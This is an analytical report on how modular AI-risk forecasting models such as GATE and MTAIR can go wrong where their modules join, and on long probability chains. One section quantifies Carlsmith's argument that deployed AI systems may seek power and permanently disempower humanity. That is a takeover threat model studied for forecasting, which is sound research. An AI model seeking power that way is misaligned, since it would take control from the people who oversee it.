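A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. SaferAI's nine models needed thousands of estimates, so for many parameters the realistic alternative to a simulated expert is a guess by the modeler. Murray and colleagues argue that simulated experts would be valuable even if they only equaled human forecasters, because they are much faster and cheaper.

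Modelers can also repeat a simulated study whenever the evidence changes, without bringing human experts back together. Lorenz and Fritz did this with an expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. When they added observations made after the original study, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

That study also gives reason for caution about agreement between language models. For 2050, under strong warming, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both initially gave a median of about 65 millimeters, while the human median was 120. It isn't clear who is right, but the close match between the two models would have looked reassuring to someone who hadn't seen the human figure.

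A sensible compromise is to run several language models first and then ask human experts about the parameters on which the models disagree, which would probably include most of the counts. The experts should also estimate a random sample of the parameters on which the models agree, because checking only the disagreements would have missed the mistake about ransom payments.

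## Kinds of mismatch between the assumptions of joined modules

The mistake about ransom payments is an interface mismatch, in which two joined modules assume different things about the quantity passed between them or about the world it describes. The risk model needed one figure and most of the simulated experts started from another, but both are in dollars and the formula would work with either, so no software would have reported an error.

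Mismatches come in at least five kinds:

| Kind | What differs between the modules |
|---|---|
| Definition | The meaning of the quantity, including its units |
| Exogenous or endogenous | Whether the quantity is fixed from outside or responds to the rest of the model |
| Time and end state | The period a module covers, and what happens when it ends |
| Behavior | Who makes the decisions, what they want and what they know |
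| Background scenario | What the rest of the world is like |

This classification is original to this report, as are the comparisons between models below, except those with a cited source. A mismatch isn't always an error, because every model simplifies, and some simplifications change the answer by much less than the uncertainty in a single parameter does.

### Tasks, occupations and transformative AI

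In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some of the researchers, chosen at random, when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

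An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The researchers were assigned to the two questions at random, so both groups should have held much the same opinions about AI, and the questions themselves probably caused the gap. The group asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of more obstacles.

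AI has advanced so quickly since then that both dates are mainly of historical interest. But they show that a survey can give modelers different dates for what sounds like the same event, depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. If a module on unemployment needed the date for occupations but received the date for tasks, it would start decades too early by the researchers' estimates.

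Definitions still matter in the 2026 forecasts, which have much shorter timelines. Lifland and his colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but they think AI able to do all white-collar work is only about as likely as not to arrive before 2028. A module about office jobs that used the first milestone as its starting date would treat the second as expected by then too.

GATE has a mismatch of this kind in one of its most important parameters, the 10^36.5 operations needed for full automation. Epoch AI's documentation defines this as the effective compute needed to train AI that can automate all tasks, including physical ones. But the number comes from Ajeya Cotra's estimate for *transformative* AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI might have that much effect without being able to do every physical task.

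Suppose that 10^36.5 operations are enough to automate only 80% of tasks. If automation still starts to rise from 10% at 10^30.5 operations, each tenfold increase in compute automates about 12% of tasks instead of 15%. Automating the last 20% then requires another 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50 times as much compute.

The units seem to differ too. Cotra estimated the computing power needed for training with 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to the start of 2025. By default, Epoch AI assumes that software efficiency grows by 70% a year. At that rate, algorithms would become about 14 times as efficient in five years, so a requirement based on 2020 algorithms should be divided by about 14 before it is used in GATE. The documentation doesn't describe this conversion.

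These two corrections go in opposite directions, and both are small compared with the parameter's recommended range of 10^33 to 10^41, so the mismatch is tolerable for most purposes. But the unit conversion has a known direction and takes one line of arithmetic, so there is little reason to leave it out.

A second parameter in GATE has two definitions in the same document. The parameter sets how early automation begins, and it resembles Davidson's measure in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* of the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Epoch AI's written description defines the parameter by the range over which more compute automates more tasks, which starts at 10% in GATE, but its formula starts at 20%. With the default value of 0.55, automation begins to rise at about 10^30.6 operations under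 the first definition, more than five times as many as the roughly 10^29.8 under the second. Someone who copies the parameter into another model needs to know which definition the code uses.

In models of misuse, the word "AI" can also refer to different things in different modules. Jackson and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which also includes the tools and software around the model, and argue that most risk models should assess the system. If one module uses test results from the model alone, but the next assumes that attackers use it with good tools, the risk estimate will probably be too low.

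The simplest way to find such mismatches is to write down each module's definition of the quantity passed between them, with its units and reference date, and compare the two word for word. This would catch the difference between 2020 and 2025 algorithms. It might not catch the difference between tasks and occupations, because those definitions look equivalent. To find that kind of mismatch, a modeler could copy the survey's design and ask half of the experts in the sending module's wording and the other half in the receiving module's.

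### A fixed budget in a growing economy

In MTAIR's hardware module, an AI project's budget eventually grows in line with the world economy, whose growth rate is exogenous. In the takeoff module, economic growth is endogenous because AI speeds it up.

The hardware module covers the years before HLMI and the growth speedup applies afterward, so the two modules don't directly contradict each other. The mismatch is in the period just before HLMI, when less capable AI might already be raising economic growth. The MTAIR team acknowledged leaving out this effect. But it did allow AI in that period to speed up work on algorithms, and it listed AI's help among the things that might keep hardware improving. In MTAIR, the same AI systems can therefore improve the technology without raising growth in the economy that funds it.

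Some invented figures show how much this might matter. Suppose that HLMI is ten years away and that the budget grows exactly as fast as the economy. If growth is 3% a year throughout, the budget is multiplied by

1.03¹⁰ = 1.34

If AI raises growth to 20% a year for the last five years, the budget is multiplied by

1.03⁵ × 1.20⁵ = 2.88

The second budget is 2.15 times the first, so the simplification reduces the project's computing power by slightly more than one doubling. This is small compared with the uncertainty in how much computing power HLMI requires, which spans several orders of magnitude, each equal to 3.3 doublings. GATE's range for full automation covers eight orders of magnitude, or about 27 doublings.

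The missing doubling of the budget would bring HLMI forward by about a year. GATE's starting rates are 27.5% a year for hardware efficiency and 70% for software efficiency. With a budget that grows by 3% a year, effective compute is multiplied by 1.275 × 1.70 × 1.03, or about 2.2, each year. Leaving out the doubling is a harmless simplification in a forecast with a range of several decades, but it would be an error in a model meant to predict how much companies will spend on chips.

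The simplification becomes less accurate the longer fast growth lasts. Ten years of 20% growth would multiply the budget by 6.2, which is 4.6 times the figure for steady growth, or more than two doublings.

GATE's assumption that the general level of technology, *A*, never changes is much harder to ignore. It means that AI can do more of the existing work but can't contribute to scientific progress outside AI. *GATE* acknowledges that this omits one of the mechanisms that have most interested economists, and that its results may therefore be too conservative. Output in the model is proportional to *A*, so if AI-driven research doubled *A*, output would double with the same number of workers and machines.

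Erdil and colleagues kept *A* fixed for a practical reason. If AI improved technology in general, many settings would produce growth that accelerates without limit. Future consumption would then have no upper bound, and the planner could not easily compare plans. Fixing *A* is reasonable for a model that has to run, but it leaves GATE with no input for the main result of a connected module on AI and scientific discovery.

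This kind of mismatch is the easiest to find. A modeler can list every variable in each module, note whether the module sets or computes it, and look for variables that one module sets and another computes. To find out whether a mismatch matters, the modeler can replace the fixed value with the computed one and see how much the final answer changes, as in the budget example.

### What happens when a module's period ends

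In GATE, the compute devoted to training AI falls to zero once AI can do everything that people do. Epoch AI explains that training compute is useful in the model mainly because it increases the share of tasks AI can do, which can't exceed 100%.

In the model's equations, training also reduces the computation needed to run AI. With the default settings, AI can first do every task when the training run reaches 10^34 operations, but it has to run for up to 100,000 times longer on the hardest tasks. A digital worker on the hardest task then uses 10^29 operations a year. This falls to 10^24 as training continues to 10^36.5 operations, after which more training brings no benefit.

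In reality, AI may be able to do valuable work that no person can do, which would give companies a strong reason to continue training it. Epoch AI makes this point and warns that GATE will probably predict poorly near and after full automation. GATE is meant to describe the years before full automation, and for those years its treatment of training is mostly a harmless simplification.

Taking each year's training compute from GATE would cause an error in a takeoff module that follows AI from full automation to superintelligence. The value from GATE would be zero at about the point when the module most depends on it. Depending on its formulas, the module might then show AI staying at the human level forever, or improving only through better algorithms. A reader could easily mistake either result for a discovery about the limits of AI.

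Assumptions about economic growth can also conflict at full automation. According to *GATE*, models in which growth comes only from accumulating more inputs often predict that growth will level off after full automation. In MTAIR, an intelligence explosion makes growth accelerate until it reaches physical limits. If a joined model used GATE until full automation and MTAIR after it, the two modules would describe opposite futures for the same economy, and the interface would give the modeler no basis for choosing between them.

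The beginning of a run is unreliable too, as the planner's huge investment in 2025 showed. A module that takes inputs from GATE should therefore use only the middle years of a run.

Even those years depend somewhat on the end state, because the planner looks far ahead. At GATE's default discount rate, utility 20 years from now still has about 39% of the weight of utility today. If the model undervalues training after full automation, the planner may also invest too much or too little before it.

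Modules can also assume different time periods for the same number. If a safety module returns a 10% chance of a serious accident per *decade*, and the next module treats it as 10% per *year*, the implied chance of at least one accident in ten years rises from 10% to 65%. Labeling the number with its period would prevent this mistake.

GATE's end state is harder to spot from labels, because "training compute per year" is a clear label even when the value is zero. A better test is to run the joined model well past the point where one module takes over from another. Quantities that suddenly stop changing, or that stay at zero or at a maximum, often show where a module has reached the limit of what it can represent.

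### One planner or several rivals

GATE's planner has no competitors, but in MTAIR companies or governments may race to build HLMI. A race increases the budget for AI and speeds up work on algorithms. It also makes developers more likely to keep their innovations secret, and leading projects more likely to eliminate or absorb the ones behind them.

Erdil and colleagues chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. As *GATE* explains, the model therefore can't represent a company releasing a new ability early, or holding it back, in response to market conditions. It also has no wages, prices or interest rates, which would have provided more numbers to compare with real data.

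GATE's planner spends far more on AI than MTAIR's racers, though one might expect a race to cost more than cooperation. The planner starts by putting about a quarter of world output into AI. Even if every country spent 1% of its GDP on AI, as the richest one does in MTAIR's most expensive case, the total would be about a twenty-fifth of what the planner spends.

The difference comes from how each team chose its numbers. GATE's planner counts all the future benefits of AI to everyone and assumes by default that full automation is certain to be possible. The MTAIR team based its investment limit on the Apollo and Manhattan programs, which governments funded without knowing whether they would succeed. A joined model that took its investment from GATE and its politics from MTAIR would set spending as if the world were united, while also assuming that it is divided and secretive.

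How much does it matter for the technical part of the model? GATE puts all training compute into a single training run. Suppose three equal companies split it instead. Each run would be a third as large, and with GATE's default formula the share of tasks AI could do would be lower by

0.15 × log₁₀ 3 = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. With ten equal companies, the loss would be 15 points. Epoch AI defends the single run partly on the grounds that a few large companies already account for most training compute, and for three companies the error does seem tolerable.

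Duplicated research matters even less. If three companies secretly repeated one another's software research, they would progress only as fast as one company with a third of their total budget. In GATE, tripling the research budget speeds up progress by a factor of only 3^0.14, or about 1.17, so progress would be about 14% slower than if the companies had cooperated.

Assuming a single planner is therefore fairly harmless when estimating what AI could do with a given amount of money, but it would be a serious error when estimating what developers will do with a dangerous system. In the three-module example at the start, the probability that somebody deployed an unaligned system after a fast takeoff was 0.9. Rivalry could explain such a high probability, since each developer might fear that another would deploy first. A single planner who cared about the harm would have no rivals and could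 wait.

A modeler could still combine GATE's investment with the 0.9, but this would assume that companies cooperate on spending and compete on safety. That is possible, since companies might share the cost of power plants and chip factories while keeping their release dates secret. But somebody should argue for that assumption, and joining the modules can introduce it without anyone having chosen it.

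The people in two modules may also learn from evidence in different ways. GATE can optionally model investors who don't know how many tasks AI will eventually be able to do. In Epoch AI's example, investors start with three possibilities. When AI passes 50% of tasks, they rule out the first and divide its probability equally between the other two. Bayes' rule, which a Bayesian network follows, would instead divide it in proportion to the probabilities those two already had.

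| Most tasks AI can ever do | At the start | After AI passes 50%, in GATE | After AI passes 50%, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 30% | 55% | 60% |
| 100% | 20% | 45% | 40% |

The difference is small here, but it can be large. If the investors had started with 49% for the second possibility and 1% for the third, GATE's rule would raise the chance of full automation from 1% to 26%, while Bayes' rule would raise it to 2%. A joined model with GATE's investors in one module and a Bayesian network in another would then contain two very different probabilities of full automation based on the same evidence.

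A modeler can find mismatches in behavior by listing each decision in the joined model, along with who makes it, what they want and what they know. The modules conflict if they assign the same decision, such as how much to spend on AI, to different actors. The planner would be easy to find this way, but the rule for updating beliefs would be harder because it appears only in a worked example and in the code.

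### The world an expert has in mind

An expert who estimates one number has to make assumptions about the rest of the world. If the question doesn't specify them, each expert will supply their own, and these may differ between experts from different fields.

How fast institutions adopt AI is probably one of the most important differences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe AI as a transformative technology but expect its effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by progress in AI's abilities. They contrast this with a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove these limits.

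Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had set out a related position in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" in their sense, and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. An economic historian asked about AI in 2035 might think of factories slowly rearranging their machines around electric motors, while a machine learning researcher might think of millions of tireless digital workers. Both could give careful answers, but a modeler who received only the numbers could not tell that they rested on different assumptions about AI.

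GATE assumes fast adoption, with digital workers able to start on a task as soon as AI can do it and there is enough computing power. *GATE* notes that the model leaves out rules that might reserve some work, such as that of lawyers and judges, for people. In their survey, Grace and colleagues told researchers to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

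A delay in adoption could make a large difference. Suppose the effective compute of the largest training run grows tenfold a year. Under GATE's default formula, AI then goes from being able to do 10% of tasks to being able to do all of them in six years. If companies take five years to adopt what AI can do, they will be using it for only 25% of tasks when it becomes able to do 100%. A labor market expert who assumed such a delay would expect much less unemployment at "full automation" than GATE's definition suggests.

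The trouble gets worse when two estimates that depend on adoption are multiplied. Here is an invented example about cyberattacks, with losses relative to a world without AI:

| | Defenders adopt AI quickly | Defenders adopt AI slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers adopt AI quickly | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Attackers adopt AI slowly | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The first number in each product is the change in the number of attacks, and the second is the change in the share that succeed. If everybody adopts AI at the same speed, losses stay the same whether that speed is fast or slow. But the modeler may ask a cybercrime specialist about attacks and a corporate security specialist about defenses. If the first assumes fast adoption and the second assumes slow adoption, the modeled losses will double.

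That result could be right. Murray and colleagues think attackers usually adopt new technology sooner than defenders, and if so, the top right cell is the realistic one. But the modeler should choose it for that reason. In this example, it would have depended on which two specialists happened to answer the questions, and a different pair could just as easily have produced 0.5.

This is the hardest of the five kinds to find, because the assumption isn't written down in either module. The joined model can have matching definitions and correct units, and run without errors, even when the mismatch is present. It is also easy to confuse with the common assumption that parameters are independent, a related but separate problem. In the cyberattack example, the modeler could represent the dependence between attack and defense perfectly and still get a misleading answer if each specialist assumed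 a different state of the world.

Some estimates hardly depend on the background scenario. A neuroscientist judging whether the neocortex is uniform, a question in MTAIR's module on analogies, should give the same answer however quickly law firms buy AI software. For such questions, it is harmless if experts imagine different scenarios, and describing one in detail would waste their time.

A modeler can find out which questions are sensitive to the speed of AI adoption by asking the same expert for each number twice, once for a world in which institutions adopt AI within a year or two and once for a world in which they take decades. If the two answers are close, the question doesn't need to specify the speed of adoption. If they are far apart, the original question had no single answer, and the modeler needs to know which world the other experts were describing before using either number.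 This test covers only the differences that somebody thought to ask about. Two experts who assume the same speed of adoption may still make different assumptions about whether there is a war over Taiwan or whether governments have nationalized the leading AI companies.

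## How a mismatch changes the final number

In the three-module example, the overall chance that somebody deploys an unaligned system is 0.30. If the safety specialist assumes a fast takeoff and the strategist assumes a slow one, the model returns 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is close to the right answer only by luck. If both assume a fast takeoff, it returns 0.72.

### What marginal probabilities leave out

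Specialists can avoid that mistake by averaging over both takeoff speeds before they answer. The safety module then returns its marginal probability, 0.45. The strategic module does the same and returns 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. Multiplying the two gives

0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25

instead of 0.30. Both specialists did their sums correctly and used the same forecast of takeoff speed, yet the answer is too low by about a sixth.

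The 0.55 is an average over all futures, but the model needs an average over only the futures in which alignment is unsolved. Alignment is unsolved in 450 of every 1,000 futures, and 240 of those 450 (53%) have a fast takeoff, compared with 30% of all futures. Somebody deploys the system in 300 of the 450, or 67%, so the correct result is 0.45 × 0.67 = 0.30.

The missing amount has a simple formula when the shared variable has two values. If *p* is the chance of a fast takeoff, the loss is *p*(1 − *p*), times the difference that takeoff speed makes to alignment, times the difference it makes to deployment:

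0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.3) × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.0525

Statisticians call this quantity a covariance. It is zero if takeoff speed affects only one of the two modules, and passing on marginal probabilities then causes no error. It can also be negative. If a fast takeoff frightened governments into restricting AI, the chance of deployment might be 0.4 after a fast takeoff and 0.9 after a slow one. Multiplying the marginal probabilities would then give 0.34 instead of the correct 0.285.

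### Six steps with a shared cause

The error grows quickly as a chain gets longer. If six steps each have a marginal probability of 0.5 and are independent, the chance that all six happen is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016.

Now suppose the steps share a cause. In half of all possible worlds, conditions are favorable and each step has a probability of 0.9. In the other half, each has a probability of 0.1. Every step still has a marginal probability of 0.5, but the chance of all six is

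0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.27

which is 17 times as high. With only two steps, the shared cause would have raised the answer from 0.25 to 0.41. With ten, it would have multiplied the answer by nearly 180.

Each success is evidence that conditions are favorable, so the right probability for the next step rises:

| Steps completed | Chance that conditions are favorable | Chance that the next step happens |
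|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 89% |
| 3 or more | Over 99.8% | 90% |

A similar mismatch appeared in August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. As Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts, Silver gave each stage a 50% chance and the whole chain 2%. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. The corresponding figure in the shared-cause example is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Whatever had helped Trump pass four stages was likely to help with the other two. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, and Yudkowsky grants that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable.

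### Why models assume independence anyway

Most current models, like SaferAI's, still treat their parameters as independent, which is often implausible. In Jackson and colleagues' example, an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

Correlations between parameters are hard to include in a model because there are many to estimate, usually without data. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 5 parameters to 10 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty in the correlations can defeat the purpose of adding them, and see this as a practical argument for models with few parameters.

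Even a full set of correlations might not be enough to describe how the steps depend on each other. The six steps above form 15 pairs, but a complete description of six yes-or-no events requires 63 probabilities. If the modeler has found the right shared cause, the description needs at most 13: the chance of favorable conditions, and two probabilities for each step.

Assuming independence sets all 15 correlations to zero, when in the example each one is 0.64, so it is a less modest choice than it can look, even though it adds no new numbers. A modeler who has no idea of the true value would do better to try a few values and see how much the answer changes.

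### The earliest of seven pathways

Dates can go wrong in a similar way. MTAIR uses the earliest date among its seven paths to HLMI, and the team acknowledges that this favors whichever path's estimate errs furthest on the early side.

Suppose all seven paths would really succeed in 2040, and the estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of ten years. Some estimates will be too early and others too late, but the model keeps only the earliest. On average, the earliest of seven such estimates is 13.5 years too soon, which puts HLMI in 2026. This bias comes entirely from taking the earliest estimate, since each estimate is unbiased on its own.

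Requiring several conditions has the opposite effect. If a path needs both hardware and software, the model uses the later of the two estimated dates. If both are truly due in 2040 and their estimates have the same ten-year errors, the later estimate is 5.6 years too late on average. With three conditions, it is 8.5 years too late on average.

In a simplified version of the model with seven paths, two conditions for each and independent errors, the two biases only partly cancel, leaving a date about 5.3 years too early. But MTAIR's errors are not independent, because the same hardware forecast feeds the different paths. If that forecast is ten years too optimistic, the error affects all of them, and comparing paths won't reveal it. Shared errors do reduce the bias from choosing the earliest path. If half of the variance in the seven estimates came from a shared source, that choice would make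 the date 9.6 years too early instead of 13.5.

This applies to errors in the estimates, not to real differences between the paths. If the seven technologies would in fact mature at widely different times, the first would arrive early, and choosing the earliest date would be correct. A simulation that draws seven dates at random doesn't separate real differences from estimation errors, so the modeler has to decide how much each contributes to the spread.

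### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known long product in this field is the argument that MTAIR's successor model borrowed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% |
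| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that won't seek power is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

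The running product may also explain the contradiction in AMTAIR's version of this argument, which gave human disempowerment a probability of 20.8%, exactly the product of the first three premises' probabilities. Disempowerment requires the first five premises, whose probabilities multiply to 5.4%, and that figure would have been consistent with AMTAIR's 5% for catastrophe. The software may have taken the running product two premises too early.

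Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the Multiple-Stage Fallacy, and describes three ways it can make an event look too unlikely. People may give each step a probability without assuming that the earlier steps happened, as Silver probably did. They may overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps drives the product toward zero. Somebody who never goes above 90% can't give a ten-step chain more than 35%, even if every step is certain.

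Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically sound, so the dispute is about whether people can supply the right ones. Jeff Kaufman had used a long chain of probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics will work, so that people frozen after death can be revived. Yudkowsky cited this as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because one was far more likely than the others. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), he wanted many more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy, and noted that businesses use it with fair success to predict how many visitors will become customers. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions down this way all the time.

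Businesses can correct their chains after watching thousands of customers, but nobody can do that for existential catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that all three problems could affect his estimate. He agrees that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, for instance if people built dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He therefore treats 5% as a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two. But he also argues that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do have many requirements.

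As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't affect the result, because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The three-premise version is more useful for comparing people. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares's answer is 17 times Carlsmith's, and the number of steps can't explain the gap because both used three. On a logarithmic scale, about 55% of the gap comes from the last premise, whether misaligned systems would disempower humanity. Most of the rest comes from how hard it is to build safe systems.

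Carlsmith's low and high settings gave results from about 1% to 40%. The range narrowed when he drew the probabilities at random from distributions, because a low draw for one premise often offset a high draw for another. He notes that this missed some correlations. For example, someone who is too optimistic about alignment may also be too optimistic about human responses.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

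*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses an even longer chain. It defines transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, with a limit of $25 an hour. The AI must also be in large-scale use by 2043.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
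| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

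The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework with ten factors is almost bound to give a low number. They defend theirs on the grounds that they made the steps general enough to cover many technical routes and estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, in a world that already has AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than today, but also a higher risk of war.

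The adjustment for war shows how hard it is to keep the background scenario consistent across the steps of a chain. Much of the 30% risk comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But earlier steps already assume a massive expansion of chip production, and one critic argued that Taiwan would probably matter much less in such a world. Sanders called this a great criticism and said their figure might be based too closely on where factories are today. The mismatch makes little difference to the conclusion, because cutting the risk from war to 10% raises the final answer only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

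The same critic found a more important gap. The list includes five kinds of events that could derail AI but none that could speed it up, such as a crisis that leads a government to spend heavily on AI. Sanders agreed that they had not explicitly included such events, and that doing so would give much higher numbers. The first five steps multiply to 1.1%, so about 99% of the probability is in worlds where AI is not on track. If extreme events made the project succeed in 2% of those worlds, the final answer would be 2.4%, six times the published one.

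Small errors in confidence also matter when there are ten of them. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 58%. If it were 79%, their product would be 10%, and if it were 93%, their product would be about 50%.

Progress since 2023 casts particular doubt on the estimates for the first two steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave them a joint probability of 24% by 2043. Lifland and his colleagues now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If the first two steps were certain, the probabilities of the other eight would multiply to 1.7%, above the 1% limit in the paper's title. Some of those eight probabilities should also rise, because if AI learns that fast, robots and chip design will probably improve faster too.

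### Lists of alternatives

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), Soares argues that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival is the outcome with many requirements. He thinks long chains wrongly place those requirements on ruin. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

But a list of alternative routes to disaster can mislead in the other direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 5%. The chance that at least one happens is 40%. Someone who thinks 5% is a little too confident and assigns each route 10% instead gets 65%. Adding more routes pushes the answer toward certainty.

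When events are alternative routes to disaster, ignoring a shared cause has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If the six events in the earlier example were alternative routes, treating them as independent would give a 98% chance that at least one happens. With the shared cause, the chance is 73%, because in unfavorable conditions usually none of them happens. Each route must also be enough to cause disaster by itself, and the argument for that may be another long chain. A reader can't tell whether an estimate is too high or too low just from whether it multiplies requirements or lists alternatives.

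### When a mismatch does not matter

Some mismatches are too small to worry about. For example, MTAIR's assumption of fixed economic growth introduces an error of about one doubling of computing power, while its estimates of how much HLMI needs span many doublings. Jackson and colleagues suggest that an error in a parameter may matter less if large changes in that parameter hardly affect the final output.

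A mismatch can also change every estimate without changing the decision. Jackson and colleagues describe a case in which two models produce different estimates of yearly damage but rank the possible interventions in the same order. A government choosing which defense to pay for may need only that ranking.

A mismatch can pass the first of these tests and fail the second. In the three-module example, using only marginal probabilities lowers the estimated risk by 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the 18% to 42% range from uncertainty about takeoff speed alone. Three invented policies illustrate the second test. The first slows AI down, cutting the chance of a fast takeoff from 0.3 to 0.15. The second limits deployment, cutting its probability after a fast takeoff from 0.9 to 0.6. The third pays for safety research that needs time to work, so it lowers the chance of unsolved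 alignment from 0.3 to 0.1, but only if takeoff is slow.

| Policy | Risk in the full model | Risk using only marginal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 24.8% |
| Slow AI down | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| Limit deployment | 22.8% | 20.7% |
| Fund slow-acting safety research | 24.4% | 17.1% |

The research program is the worst of the three policies in the full model and the best in the simplified one. Most of the danger is in worlds with a fast takeoff, where the research doesn't help, but the marginal probabilities don't show this. A modeler who only compared the 5-point error with the overall uncertainty would recommend the wrong policy.

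A mismatch that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged can still affect a decision that depends on a fixed limit. For example, if a mix-up over units doubles the estimated losses under every policy, a loss of $600 million becomes $1.2 billion, wrongly putting it above a $1 billion threshold like the one in California's SB 53.

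## What coupled climate models and nuclear risk studies found at their interfaces

Climate economists and nuclear engineers have been joining modules for about half a century. They can also check some modules separately, against physics or equipment failure records, so their experience gives some idea of how large mismatches between modules get in practice.

### A climate module that warmed too slowly

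In Nordhaus's climate model, DICE, the carbon and temperature modules use a handful of equations to turn emissions into warming, in place of the huge models climate scientists use. *The climate in climate economics* (Folini, Kübler and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of those huge models needs over 3,000 hours of processor time to simulate a single year. Economists can't use it because they have to simulate centuries of climate repeatedly while searching for the best policy.

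Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2020), in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, compared the simplified climate models used in several leading economic models with climate scientists' own models. In the standard test, modelers add 100 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly ten years of emissions, to the present atmosphere all at once. Most of the resulting warming arrives within about a decade in the scientists' models, but takes far longer in most of the economic models. Few of the economic models accounted for how oceans and forests absorb less carbon as they fill up and the planet warms.

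The 2016 version of DICE shows how large the delay could be. After a sudden rise in carbon dioxide, the air warms toward a new temperature. If the slow warming of the deep ocean is ignored, the air closes about 13% of the remaining gap every five years under DICE's published settings, and about 70% under settings fitted to the average of the scientists' models.

Economists give less weight to harm that comes later, so a delay in warming lowers the value of preventing emissions. This is what $100 of future damage is worth today:

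| Discount rate | Damage after 10 years | Damage after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $82 | $37 |
| 5% | $61 | $9 |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% cuts the present value of damage by a quarter if the damage comes early, but by more than three quarters if it comes late. The journal version of the comparison (2021) reports that, with the same economic module throughout, the delay made the recommended carbon price too low and too sensitive to the discount rate. Leaving out the weakening of carbon uptake by oceans and forests lowered the price further.

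Folini and colleagues agreed that DICE-2016 warmed too slowly, but found that its carbon module left too much carbon dioxide in the air, which had the opposite effect. The temperature result of the test with 100 billion tonnes of carbon reflects both flaws, so they used that test to check the carbon module alone and tested the temperature module with an instant quadrupling of carbon dioxide.

Dietz and colleagues had recommended replacing the climate modules, but Folini and colleagues kept DICE's equations and changed only the numbers in them. With the same economic settings, the repaired model gave nearly the same recommended carbon price as the original. But the price depended much less on the discount rate, and long-term warming was about one degree lower.

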